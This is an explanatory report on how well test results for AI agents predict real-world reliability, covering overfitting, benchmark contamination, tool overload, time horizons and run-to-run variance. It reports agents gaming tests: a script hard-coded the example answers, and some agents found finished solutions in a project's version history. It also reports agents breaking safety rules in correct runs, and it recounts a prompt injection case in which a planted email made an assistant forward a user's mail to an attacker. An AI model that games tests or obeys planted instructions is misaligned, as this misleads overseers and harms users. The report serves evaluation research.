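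The coding agent also received two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions of its product over eight hours, and after each submission it got scores and comments on the examples. Wang and colleagues then froze the product and ran it on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the written requirement that the examples left out. In the translation job, one example required translating an English document with a scanned page into Chinese. One hidden case required a Japanese version of a two-column paper in which a paragraph ran across a page break. A language model graded the results out of 100, and any run that crashed, timed out or produced no usable output scored zero.

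Five models attempted each of the ten jobs once, for a total of 50 attempts. The average score on the hidden cases was 11.2, and 20 attempts scored zero. Eight of those 20 were by Qwen3.6, the weakest model. The eleven attempts that finished with at least 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

Much of this came from programs failing to run properly. Of the 270 hidden-case runs that left a record, 157 (58%) produced nothing the grader could score, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. Almost half of those 157 crashed within a second. Typically, the program could not read its input or tried to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it. Such faults are stronger evidence of careless engineering than of the limits of generalization.

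But an error count can record a crash when the underlying fault is overfitting, which means fitting a system to the particular examples its developer can see. Qwen3.6's agent for analyzing databases was a script of 2,073 lines that never called a language model. It searched each request for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for those examples. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to as high as 99, but overfitting made it crash on all six hidden cases. Five stopped after a hundredth of a second because the request matched neither example, and the sixth failed because the script looked for a table that did not exist.

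Five other jobs measure overfitting more cleanly. In these, the coding agent had to improve a working agent using examples from the same benchmark as the hidden tasks. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the hidden tasks. Luck explains part of the difference, because the procedure kept whichever version had scored best on as few as ten examples. Wang and colleagues also found that in 14 of the 25 attempts, the coding agent had fitted the agent it was improving to the examples. One of these agents used keywords to match office tasks with instructions written for the types of task in the examples. It gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the hidden tasks.

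More time helped only partly. Wang and colleagues repeated the ten original jobs with another model, gave each run two and a half times as long and required the product to record its steps. No run timed out, but the average was still 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. For two of the agents, nobody could have predicted from the example scores which would do well on the hidden cases. The one that answered questions from documents scored 98.8 on the examples and 81.2 on the hidden cases, while the one that proved theorems scored 100 and 16.7.

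More examples didn't reliably help either. On two of the jobs, going from no examples to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points. Going from two to four barely changed one score and cut the other by more than half, but each condition had only three attempts, so chance may explain some of that.

*AgentSWE* shows that success on two examples is weak evidence of success on new ones. Even if the two examples were a random sample that the developer had never seen, two clean runs would only put the failure rate below 78% with 95% confidence. After ten rounds of revision against the same two examples, success on them sets no upper limit on the failure rate. The study does not show that agents in general fail at new tasks, because the hidden cases were demanding by design, GPT-6 Astra was not tested, and results varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 32.8, 33.3 and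 90.5 in three attempts at the same job.

### When the answers have leaked

Contamination can also make a high score misleading, even when the developer has done nothing to fit the agent to the test. It occurs when test answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can reach during the test. Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting the more serious problem for agents, because a developer can program the answers directly into the agent, whereas a model that saw them in training may not reproduce them.

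Public benchmarks are especially prone to contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material in training. The research organization Epoch AI rates this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also warns that results may not carry over to private code. A model may recognize a benchmark even if it hasn't memorized the answers. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested agents on building models for individual machines and found that they recognized most of the datasets from the documentation alone.

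Agents can also look up answers during a test, which a language model without tools cannot do. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes a private benchmark that the company Superconductor built from its own past work. Some agents found the finished solutions in the project's version history. Agents can therefore cheat even on a private benchmark if the test environment contains the answers.

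The effect on a score is easy to work out. Suppose an agent can solve half of the tasks in a benchmark by its own efforts, and the answers to 40% of the tasks have leaked. If it gets all the leaked ones right, its score is

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

Contamination can make an agent look general as well as capable, because training data drawn from the web may include public tests from many domains. An agent trained on the answers to separate tests in law, programming and travel could score highly on all three and appear to have a broad ability. Leaks may even account for some of the correlation between benchmarks, if larger models memorize more of their training data.

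Zhou and colleagues deal with this by including a scale for how unusual a question is, from common to unique. A predictor can then give less weight to success on questions a model has probably seen. The more direct remedy is to write new tasks and keep them and their answers out of the agent's reach.

### When extrapolation is justified

Test results predict performance on new tasks most reliably when the new tasks come from the same source as the tests, the developer did not tune the agent on those tests, and the answers have not leaked. The statistical limits described in the previous section then apply. If the developer tests the receipts agent on a random sample of a company's receipts, they can estimate how often it will fail on next month's, as long as the receipts stay much the same.

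Success is harder to predict on new kinds of tasks, even if they make demands that the tests have covered. A predictor with an AUROC of about 0.75 puts a success and a failure in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That is good enough for deciding which requests a person should check, or which of two models should handle a request, but not for promising that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

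A developer can test how well results on some kinds of task predict results on others by leaving out one kind at a time, predicting the agent's results on it from the rest, and then running the tests. If the developer cannot predict how the agent will do on hotel invoices from its record on receipts, there is little reason to trust a prediction about tax returns. If a request calls for something that no test has measured, such as persuading an airline to give a refund, the developer can only guess whether the agent will succeed, even if its test scores are high.

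## How does a wider range of abilities add ways to fail?

Developers widen an agent's range mostly by giving it more tools. If users want the receipts agent to also plan trips and dispute phone bills, its developer has to add a calendar, a web browser, a payment tool and a memory for users' preferences. Testers can check that each tool works by itself. But each new tool also gives the model another option it could wrongly choose, takes up space in the prompt and may conflict with the other tools. It also makes longer jobs possible, and more can go wrong in a longer job.

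### Failures with working tools

Two catalogs of agent failures from 2025 describe many such problems. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, wrote *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*. The taxonomy divides failures into security failures, such as leaked data, and safety failures, such as harm to users. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues read records of runs in which several agents worked together and sorted the failures into 14 modes, a list they call MAST.

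Suppose the receipts agent can search the user's files and a company archive. A user asks it to reconcile the March receipts, but it searches the archive, finds last year's receipts and reconciles those. No error message appears, because the archive search worked as designed. MAST has no separate entry for choosing the wrong tool, and its closest entry covers an agent whose action does not match its stated reasoning.

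Two tools can also fail together even when each works correctly. If a booking tool reports times in universal time and a calendar tool expects local time, both can pass their own tests and the user can still miss a train. Microsoft's report describes an attacker causing this kind of failure deliberately through prompt injection (text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction). An email planted an instruction in an assistant's memory, and the assistant later forwarded some of the user's messages to the attacker. The attack required tools for reading and sending email, as well as a memory. Without the memory, the assistant would have had to read the instruction again each time to follow it.

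As a task goes on, other text in the prompt can crowd out an early instruction. If a user tells the agent at the start to leave disputed rows alone, that instruction is a tiny part of the prompt 200 receipts later. It may be gone if the harness has condensed the history. MAST lists lost conversation history as a failure mode.

In a long job, an early error can make the result wrong even if every later step is done correctly. If the agent mistakes Canadian dollars for US dollars on a receipt at step 5, it can add up every column correctly and still send the accountant a wrong total at step 40.

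A tester can use these catalogs as checklists, but they do not show how often a given agent will fail in each way. Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied teams of agents, so some of their failure modes involve communication between agents and do not apply to an agent working alone.

### How many combinations are there to test?

With n tools, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2.

Ten tools can form 45 pairs, while 100 tools can form 4,950, or 110 times as many. If order matters, as it does when one tool's output goes into the other, 100 tools can form 9,900 ordered pairs. They can also form 161,700 unordered groups of three.

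These numbers measure how much a tester has to search, not how many faults there are. Most pairs consist of unrelated tools. A currency converter and a music player, for example, could run in the same agent for years without trouble. An agent with 4,950 pairs may have two faulty ones or none. But nobody knows in advance which pairs are faulty, so a developer who adds a 101st tool has 100 more pairs to check.

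One test can cover many pairs of conditions. A tester might have ten conditions to switch on or off, such as a duplicate receipt in the folder, an outdated preference in memory and an available payment tool. Testing every combination of the ten would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests, but six are enough to try every pair in all four settings (both on, both off, and each on without the other).

In one test, the tester switches every condition off, which covers "both off" for every pair. In the other five, each condition is on in a different set of three tests. There are ten such sets, one for each condition. Any two conditions must be on together at least once, because three plus three is more than five. Since their sets differ, each is also on at least once without the other. The same method covers every pair among 100 conditions in ten tests.

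Six runs would be enough for conventional software, which usually gives the same result each time. An agent may fail only occasionally under a given pair of conditions, so the tester has to repeat each test. If each of the six tests ran 300 times without a failure, the tester could use the rule of three to estimate that the average failure rate in each was below about 1%. This would take 1,800 runs, compared with 307,200 to test all 1,024 combinations the same way.

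However, the six tests may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Supplying two tools also doesn't ensure that the agent will use them together, because the model selects which tools to call. The tester has to check the record of each run to see which pairs the agent used. Someone also has to list the conditions, and for a generalist agent that list is as open-ended as the list of requests.

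### What happens when an agent has tools it does not need?

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured how much a large toolset lowers a model's performance. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They tested ten models under two conditions, with three rounds of runs for each. In the baseline, a model had only the tools that belonged with the task. In the general condition, it had the tools from all the benchmarks and had to work out from the request which ones it needed. Every tool returned output when called, so a model that picked an irrelevant one still got a normal-looking result.

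Here are the scores of three of the models, first with the relevant tools and then with all of them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 45.0 → 27.4 | 16.2 → 23.1 | 10.0 → 8.9 |
| WebVoyager (everyday web tasks) | 76.4 → 61.5 | 45.0 → 56.9 | 49.0 → 46.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 40.0 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 54.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
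| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 48.8 → 41.3 | 45.6 → 45.0 | 27.5 → 27.5 |
| MathHay (mathematics on long documents) | 64.0 → 64.0 | 32.0 → 36.0 | 61.3 → 24.0 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 60.0 → 32.0 | 49.0 → 48.0 | 50.0 → 46.0 |
| MCP-Bench (jobs needing many tools) | 95.9 → 59.1 | 96.1 → 72.9 | 81.6 → 67.2 |

All ten models did worse overall with the full set of tools, some much worse than others. Li and colleagues report that average scores fell by between 7.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) relative to the baseline. Those averages do not quite match the seven scores behind them. Simple averages of the scores give falls of 0.9% and 28.6% for the same two models, and still show all ten doing worse.

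In the experiment, a model with more tools has both more to choose from and more to read. The tool descriptions took up nearly 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the history of a run could bring the total close to 128,000. MathHay helps separate the two effects because it has no tools of its own. A model that does worse on it cannot have missed the right tool, though it may have wasted effort on a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 60.8% of its baseline score on MathHay, while GPT-5 lost nothing. Adding irrelevant tools therefore looks like a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others.

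Some search scores went up. Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that agents had borrowed tools from other benchmarks. One agent had to find a particular language model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With only a web search tool, it searched six times and found the right name but little else. With all the tools, it found a tool that queried the site's own catalog, and got the full record. The extra tools distracted agents in other tasks but were needed in this one, so a developer cannot fix the problem simply by removing tools.

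All ten models date from 2025, so the size of their score drops is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The differences among the models are more informative. GPT-5 had the best baseline average and lost about a quarter of it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost nothing by the simple average. A good score with a few relevant tools did not show which models would cope with many, so a developer has to test an agent with all the tools its users will have. A harness can shorten the prompt by loading tool descriptions only when the model looks for them, but searching for a tool then becomes another step that can fail.

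### Does more working time make up for it?

An agent that picks the wrong tool can try another, so longer runs ought to recover some of the losses. Li and colleagues tested this on five of the models by prompting each agent to keep working whenever it tried to finish, until the accumulated text reached a set length. They started a new run for each length.

Accuracy usually rose at first, then leveled off or fell. In some cases it fluctuated or fell from the start. On search tasks, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-235B rose with each increase in length from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens, but the last increase, to 128,000, brought no statistically significant gain. With only 189 tasks, each run once per length, a small gain or loss could have gone undetected.

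The results on individual tasks are more troubling than the averages, because agents got some tasks right in short runs and wrong in longer ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the growing history may interfere with reasoning that was correct earlier, or that the longer run, as a new attempt, may have taken a worse route. Their data do not show which explanation is right. They also tried having agents summarize their progress before each turn or giving them feedback from GPT-5. The feedback raised scores, especially in coding, but accuracy still eventually leveled off or fell.

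Forced continuation is harsher than ordinary use because an agent that has the right answer can normally stop, while one told to keep going may abandon it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that extra time does not reliably fix mistakes more strongly than the claim that agents get worse whenever a job is long. Separate attempts at the same task did raise the chance that at least one was right, but the models often failed to identify it.

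### Errors over many steps

If each step succeeds with probability q, steps fail independently and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step job with probability

0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%.

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, an agent will complete ten steps 90.4% of the time. This may help to explain why most agents in Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. To complete 50 steps 99% of the time, an agent could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

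The calculation ignores the agent's ability to correct its errors. If the agent notices and corrects 80% of them, only 0.2% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 50 steps 90.5% of the time. Whether it can correct an error also depends on the tool it used. It can fix a spreadsheet row, but it cannot take back an email or, in many cases, a payment. Two agents with the same error rate may therefore complete long jobs correctly at very different rates.

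Steps are a poor unit for comparing agents, since one step may list a folder and another may write a whole program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR normally gives an agent six attempts at each task, fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, called the agent's 50% time horizon. This is not how long the agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

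*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026. A person who hands over a job wants better than a 50% chance of success, so they need to know how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

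success rate = 0.5^(t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, which is the same as the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains how it could manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one.

To find the horizon for another success rate p, solve the formula for t:

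t = h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5.

This gives 0.32h for p = 80% and 0.0145h for p = 99%. With a half-life of 27 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

The constant-failure-rate model fitted Ord's data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Its 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon, while the model predicts about a third. Later agents fit less well. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only 70 minutes at 80%, where the model predicts nearly four hours.

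Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's results with a curve that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on. This is the Weibull distribution, which has a second parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate declines, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result, gave up the constant rate and put k at about 0.6 for most agents. The change makes a large difference to short tasks. These are the horizons of an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

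| Success rate wanted | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

For a fixed 50% horizon, a declining failure rate means that more of the failures come early, so the agent does worse on short tasks than Ord's first model implied and better on long ones. On a 54-hour task, it would succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%.

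Progress may close the gap, since Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, it will take about 22 months for agents to reach a 99% success rate on 27-hour tasks under a constant failure rate, or about three years if k is 0.6.

### Do agents recover from their mistakes?

Ord initially took the constant failure rate as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Hamilton found that failure rates declined faster for people, with a k of about 0.37, than for agents, whose values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. Hamilton attributes this difference to people being better at correcting errors.

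The human results do not fit a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of completing a 12-hour task. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Their success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

But a failure rate can also fall without any error correction. Imagine an agent that never fails at half of its tasks, has a 2% chance of failing at each step of the other half, and never corrects an error. It completes 68% of all 50-step jobs. Of those it completes, it would get through another 50 steps 83% of the time. Its failure rate over 50 steps appears to fall from 32% to 17%, although it never changed in any single task, because the jobs that remain after the first 50 steps are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and noted that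 mixing people of different ability could flatten the human curve in the same way.

There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much. METR reported that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon at the time, about two hours and 17 minutes, fell within that range. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, rather than from chance errors partway through.

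Length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the models barely rose as the time humans needed went from 2 minutes to 30, then rose steadily. If errors simply accumulated with time, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 98% of 2-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute ones. The nearly constant difficulty over that range is hard to reconcile with such a drop. Some of the mismatch may come from imprecise measurement, because METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

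Errors may still accumulate. All these analyses use records of whether a run passed, which do not show when it went wrong or whether the agent fixed anything. Testers could measure recovery more directly by planting a mistake. For example, they could change one amount in the receipts agent's spreadsheet halfway through a run and count how often the final total is right. Comparing the results with runs that had no planted mistake would show how much damage one error does, and planting the mistake at different points would show whether late errors are harder to repair.

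### How far to trust a reliability horizon

Estimates of the 50% horizon are fairly stable. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. The 80% horizon is much less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated a horizon of about five minutes for a leading model, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Its estimate was lower because it allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, and hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

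METR researchers replied that their simpler curve already reflects most of this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks, easy and hard. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as the official ones. The statistician suspected that the five-minute figure was too low because it came from treating rough guesses of human time as real measurements, which makes task difficulty look more variable than it is. The objection seems reasonable, but competent analysts still reach answers that differ by more than a factor of ten.

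At 99% reliability, the estimated horizon depends largely on the choice of curve. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. Both fit the existing results about equally well, and Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart where failures are as rare as 0.01%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 23 minutes and 1.4 minutes in the table are best read as showing how little is known. A developer who needs to know whether an agent completes five-minute tasks 99% of the time will learn more from running several hundred of them than from extending a curve fitted to longer tasks.

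Those errands would also have to match the work the agent will do. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. In an earlier comparison, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap still held, an agent with a 27-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes on such tasks, which make up much of a household assistant's work.

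The difference can be large even within technical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes this to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. In METR's own studies, agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

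## Why does an agent fail at a task it has already done?

A person whose agent reconciled the March receipts correctly will probably trust it with April's. Repeated tests only partly justify that trust. GPT-6 Astra attempted each ShellBench task three times under the same conditions, and 22% of its successful runs were on tasks that it also failed at least once.

### Where the variation comes from

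A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature,

probability of a token = e^(z/T) ÷ the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The software picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 12% of the time at 0.5. At 0, it always picks the higher-scoring one.

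An agent may write thousands of tokens in a run. If at 100 points it has a 5% chance of picking a different token from the most likely one, it will pick the most likely token every time in only 0.6% of runs (0.95¹⁰⁰). Most of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym in a note, but some change what the agent does next. If the receipts agent opens the spreadsheet first in one run and the receipts first in another, every later step starts from a different prompt, and the agent may make a mistake in one run that it avoids in the other.

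An agent's runs can differ even at temperature zero, which ought to make them identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each combination of model, harness and temperature. Success rates still varied at temperature zero, and for one model the spread was larger at zero (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%).

The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

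A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who concluded that the main cause of the variation is the load on the server. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. The receipts agent may therefore act differently on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday, even with the same files.

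In practice the files and tools change too. Websites go down, searches return new pages, and a harness with a memory adds notes from earlier jobs to the prompt. An agent can even change its own starting point. If it flags rows in a spreadsheet, a later run on that spreadsheet starts with those rows already flagged. Testers usually restore the same files before each run, so their results leave out this kind of variation, which users still encounter. Users also rarely word a request the same way twice.

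### Two ways to count repeated success

Researchers summarize repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it completes in every one of k runs. For a single task on which each run succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, but only a 51.2% chance of succeeding all three times. The gap widens with more runs. An agent with a 95% chance of reconciling each month's receipts correctly has only a 54% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

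Testers do not know p, so they estimate these measures from the runs they have. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 46.7%. Only two runs failed, so every choice of three includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Testers then average each measure over all the tasks.

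Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily recognize a good result and discard the others, as a programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can. The person who asked for the receipts would have to check the spreadsheet themselves. An email to the accountant takes effect on the first attempt, so a bad one can't be discarded. For most errands, pass^k is closer to what the user needs.

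### Three attempts at 100 everyday tasks

ShellBench is the largest test of this kind on everyday work. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes the November release, which covered 12 models in five harnesses and 53,100 runs. A December update by Koc and colleagues raised this to 19 models and 84,600 runs. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

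GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and its results, like the average for all agents, fall between two extremes.

| Pattern of failure | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent odds on every task | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra's actual results | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Each task always passed or always failed | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The actual results are about midway between the extremes. The three percentages imply that, of every 1,000 sets of three attempts, GPT-6 Astra passed all three in 488, two in 148, one in 115 and none in 249. Another attempt at the same task passed 86% of the time if one attempt had passed, and 23% of the time if one had failed. A user who sees the agent succeed at a job therefore has good reason to give it the same job again, but not to stop checking its work.

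Trying again therefore helps less than one would expect from the average. Running the agent three times and accepting the majority answer would not help much either. At least two attempts passed in 63.6% of cases, barely more than the 62.5% for a single attempt.

A stable average can hide this inconsistency. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in the harness Pi, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points across three attempts. Yet it passed just 52.7% of tasks all three times. The average stayed stable because tasks it newly passed on one attempt made up for others it newly failed.

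The average varies more in other tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, which could be due to chance alone.

Some of the inconsistency in ShellBench comes from the grader. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), when the researchers had the grader assess 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. This is a serious problem for a measure like pass^3, because one mistaken fail among three good attempts makes the agent look unreliable on that task. But 40 submissions are too few to show how far the 48.8% would rise with a perfect grader.

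### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

An agent can also complete a task correctly again and still do something unsafe. In the November release, 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. In the December update, which added several weaker models, the figure was 4,560 of 40,871 (the 11.2% reported earlier).

The share of correct runs that broke a safety rule ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash. A more capable model did not always have a lower rate. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 35.4% of its runs and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, but both broke a safety rule in 6.8% of their correct runs. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker model's correct runs tend to be on easier tasks, which may offer fewer chances to break a rule.

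The criteria also differ in seriousness. An agent fails one if it recommends that a company pay the same freight invoice twice. Another requires a travel plan to account for a child's school pickup, and an agent can fail it just by not mentioning the pickup.

For someone who gives an agent the same job every month, the effect of its failures depends on whether they recur on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra broke a safety rule in 6.5% of its correct runs. If these violations always occurred on the same tasks, 6.5% of users with monthly jobs would see one every month and the rest would never see one. If the violations were independent across runs, 55% of users would see at least one in 12 correct runs.

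### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

ShellBench kept the request and the files fixed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also deliberately changed the conditions. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures that a tester can calculate for an agent.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | How the researchers tested it |
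|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaves the same way under identical conditions | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Copes with changed conditions | Reworded requests, injected tool faults and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Gives confidence ratings that match its results | Asked it to rate its confidence after each run |
| Safety | Keeps to its rules, and does little damage when it breaks one | Had a language model review the record of each run |

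The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended questions that require web searches, files and calculations. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a run succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any variation would come from other sources. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not let users change the temperature, so these ran at their default settings. The simulated customer in τ-bench is also a language model, so its replies may have differed from run to run.

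The main measure of consistency looks only at whether runs of the same task have the same outcome:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1. Four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also score 1, since the agent did the same thing every time. An agent that succeeded by the toss of a coin would average 0.2 over many tasks, not 0, because five tosses rarely split evenly.

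The researchers have published detailed results for each model, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The best possible score is 1 in every row below except accuracy.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
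| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku but was only slightly more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks every time. The sample is also very small. The accuracy and consistency figures fit three runs of each task, not five. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 passed some runs and failed others on five of the 26 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on seven, a difference of only two tasks.

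Agents used a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can vary more.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. They divided the success rate on these versions by the rate on the originals and capped the result at 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 on τ-bench, so its success rate was about an eighth lower on the reworded requests than on the originals.

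Some models' performance dropped much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Misreading a request does limited damage when an agent can take only a few kinds of action, but on the open web it may lead the agent to run an entirely different search. This is a concern for generalist agents because their users will word requests in many different ways.

Part of the loss may come from rewordings that changed the request. In an example from one of the stronger settings, which the main results did not use, a traveler's "3 checked bags" became three bags in total. If an agent then booked the wrong number of checked bags, the mistake would not be evidence that it was unreliable.

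The researchers also made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and garbled replies. Nearly all the models handled these failures well. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* calls it counterintuitive that agents tolerate real technical faults but have trouble with changes in phrasing.

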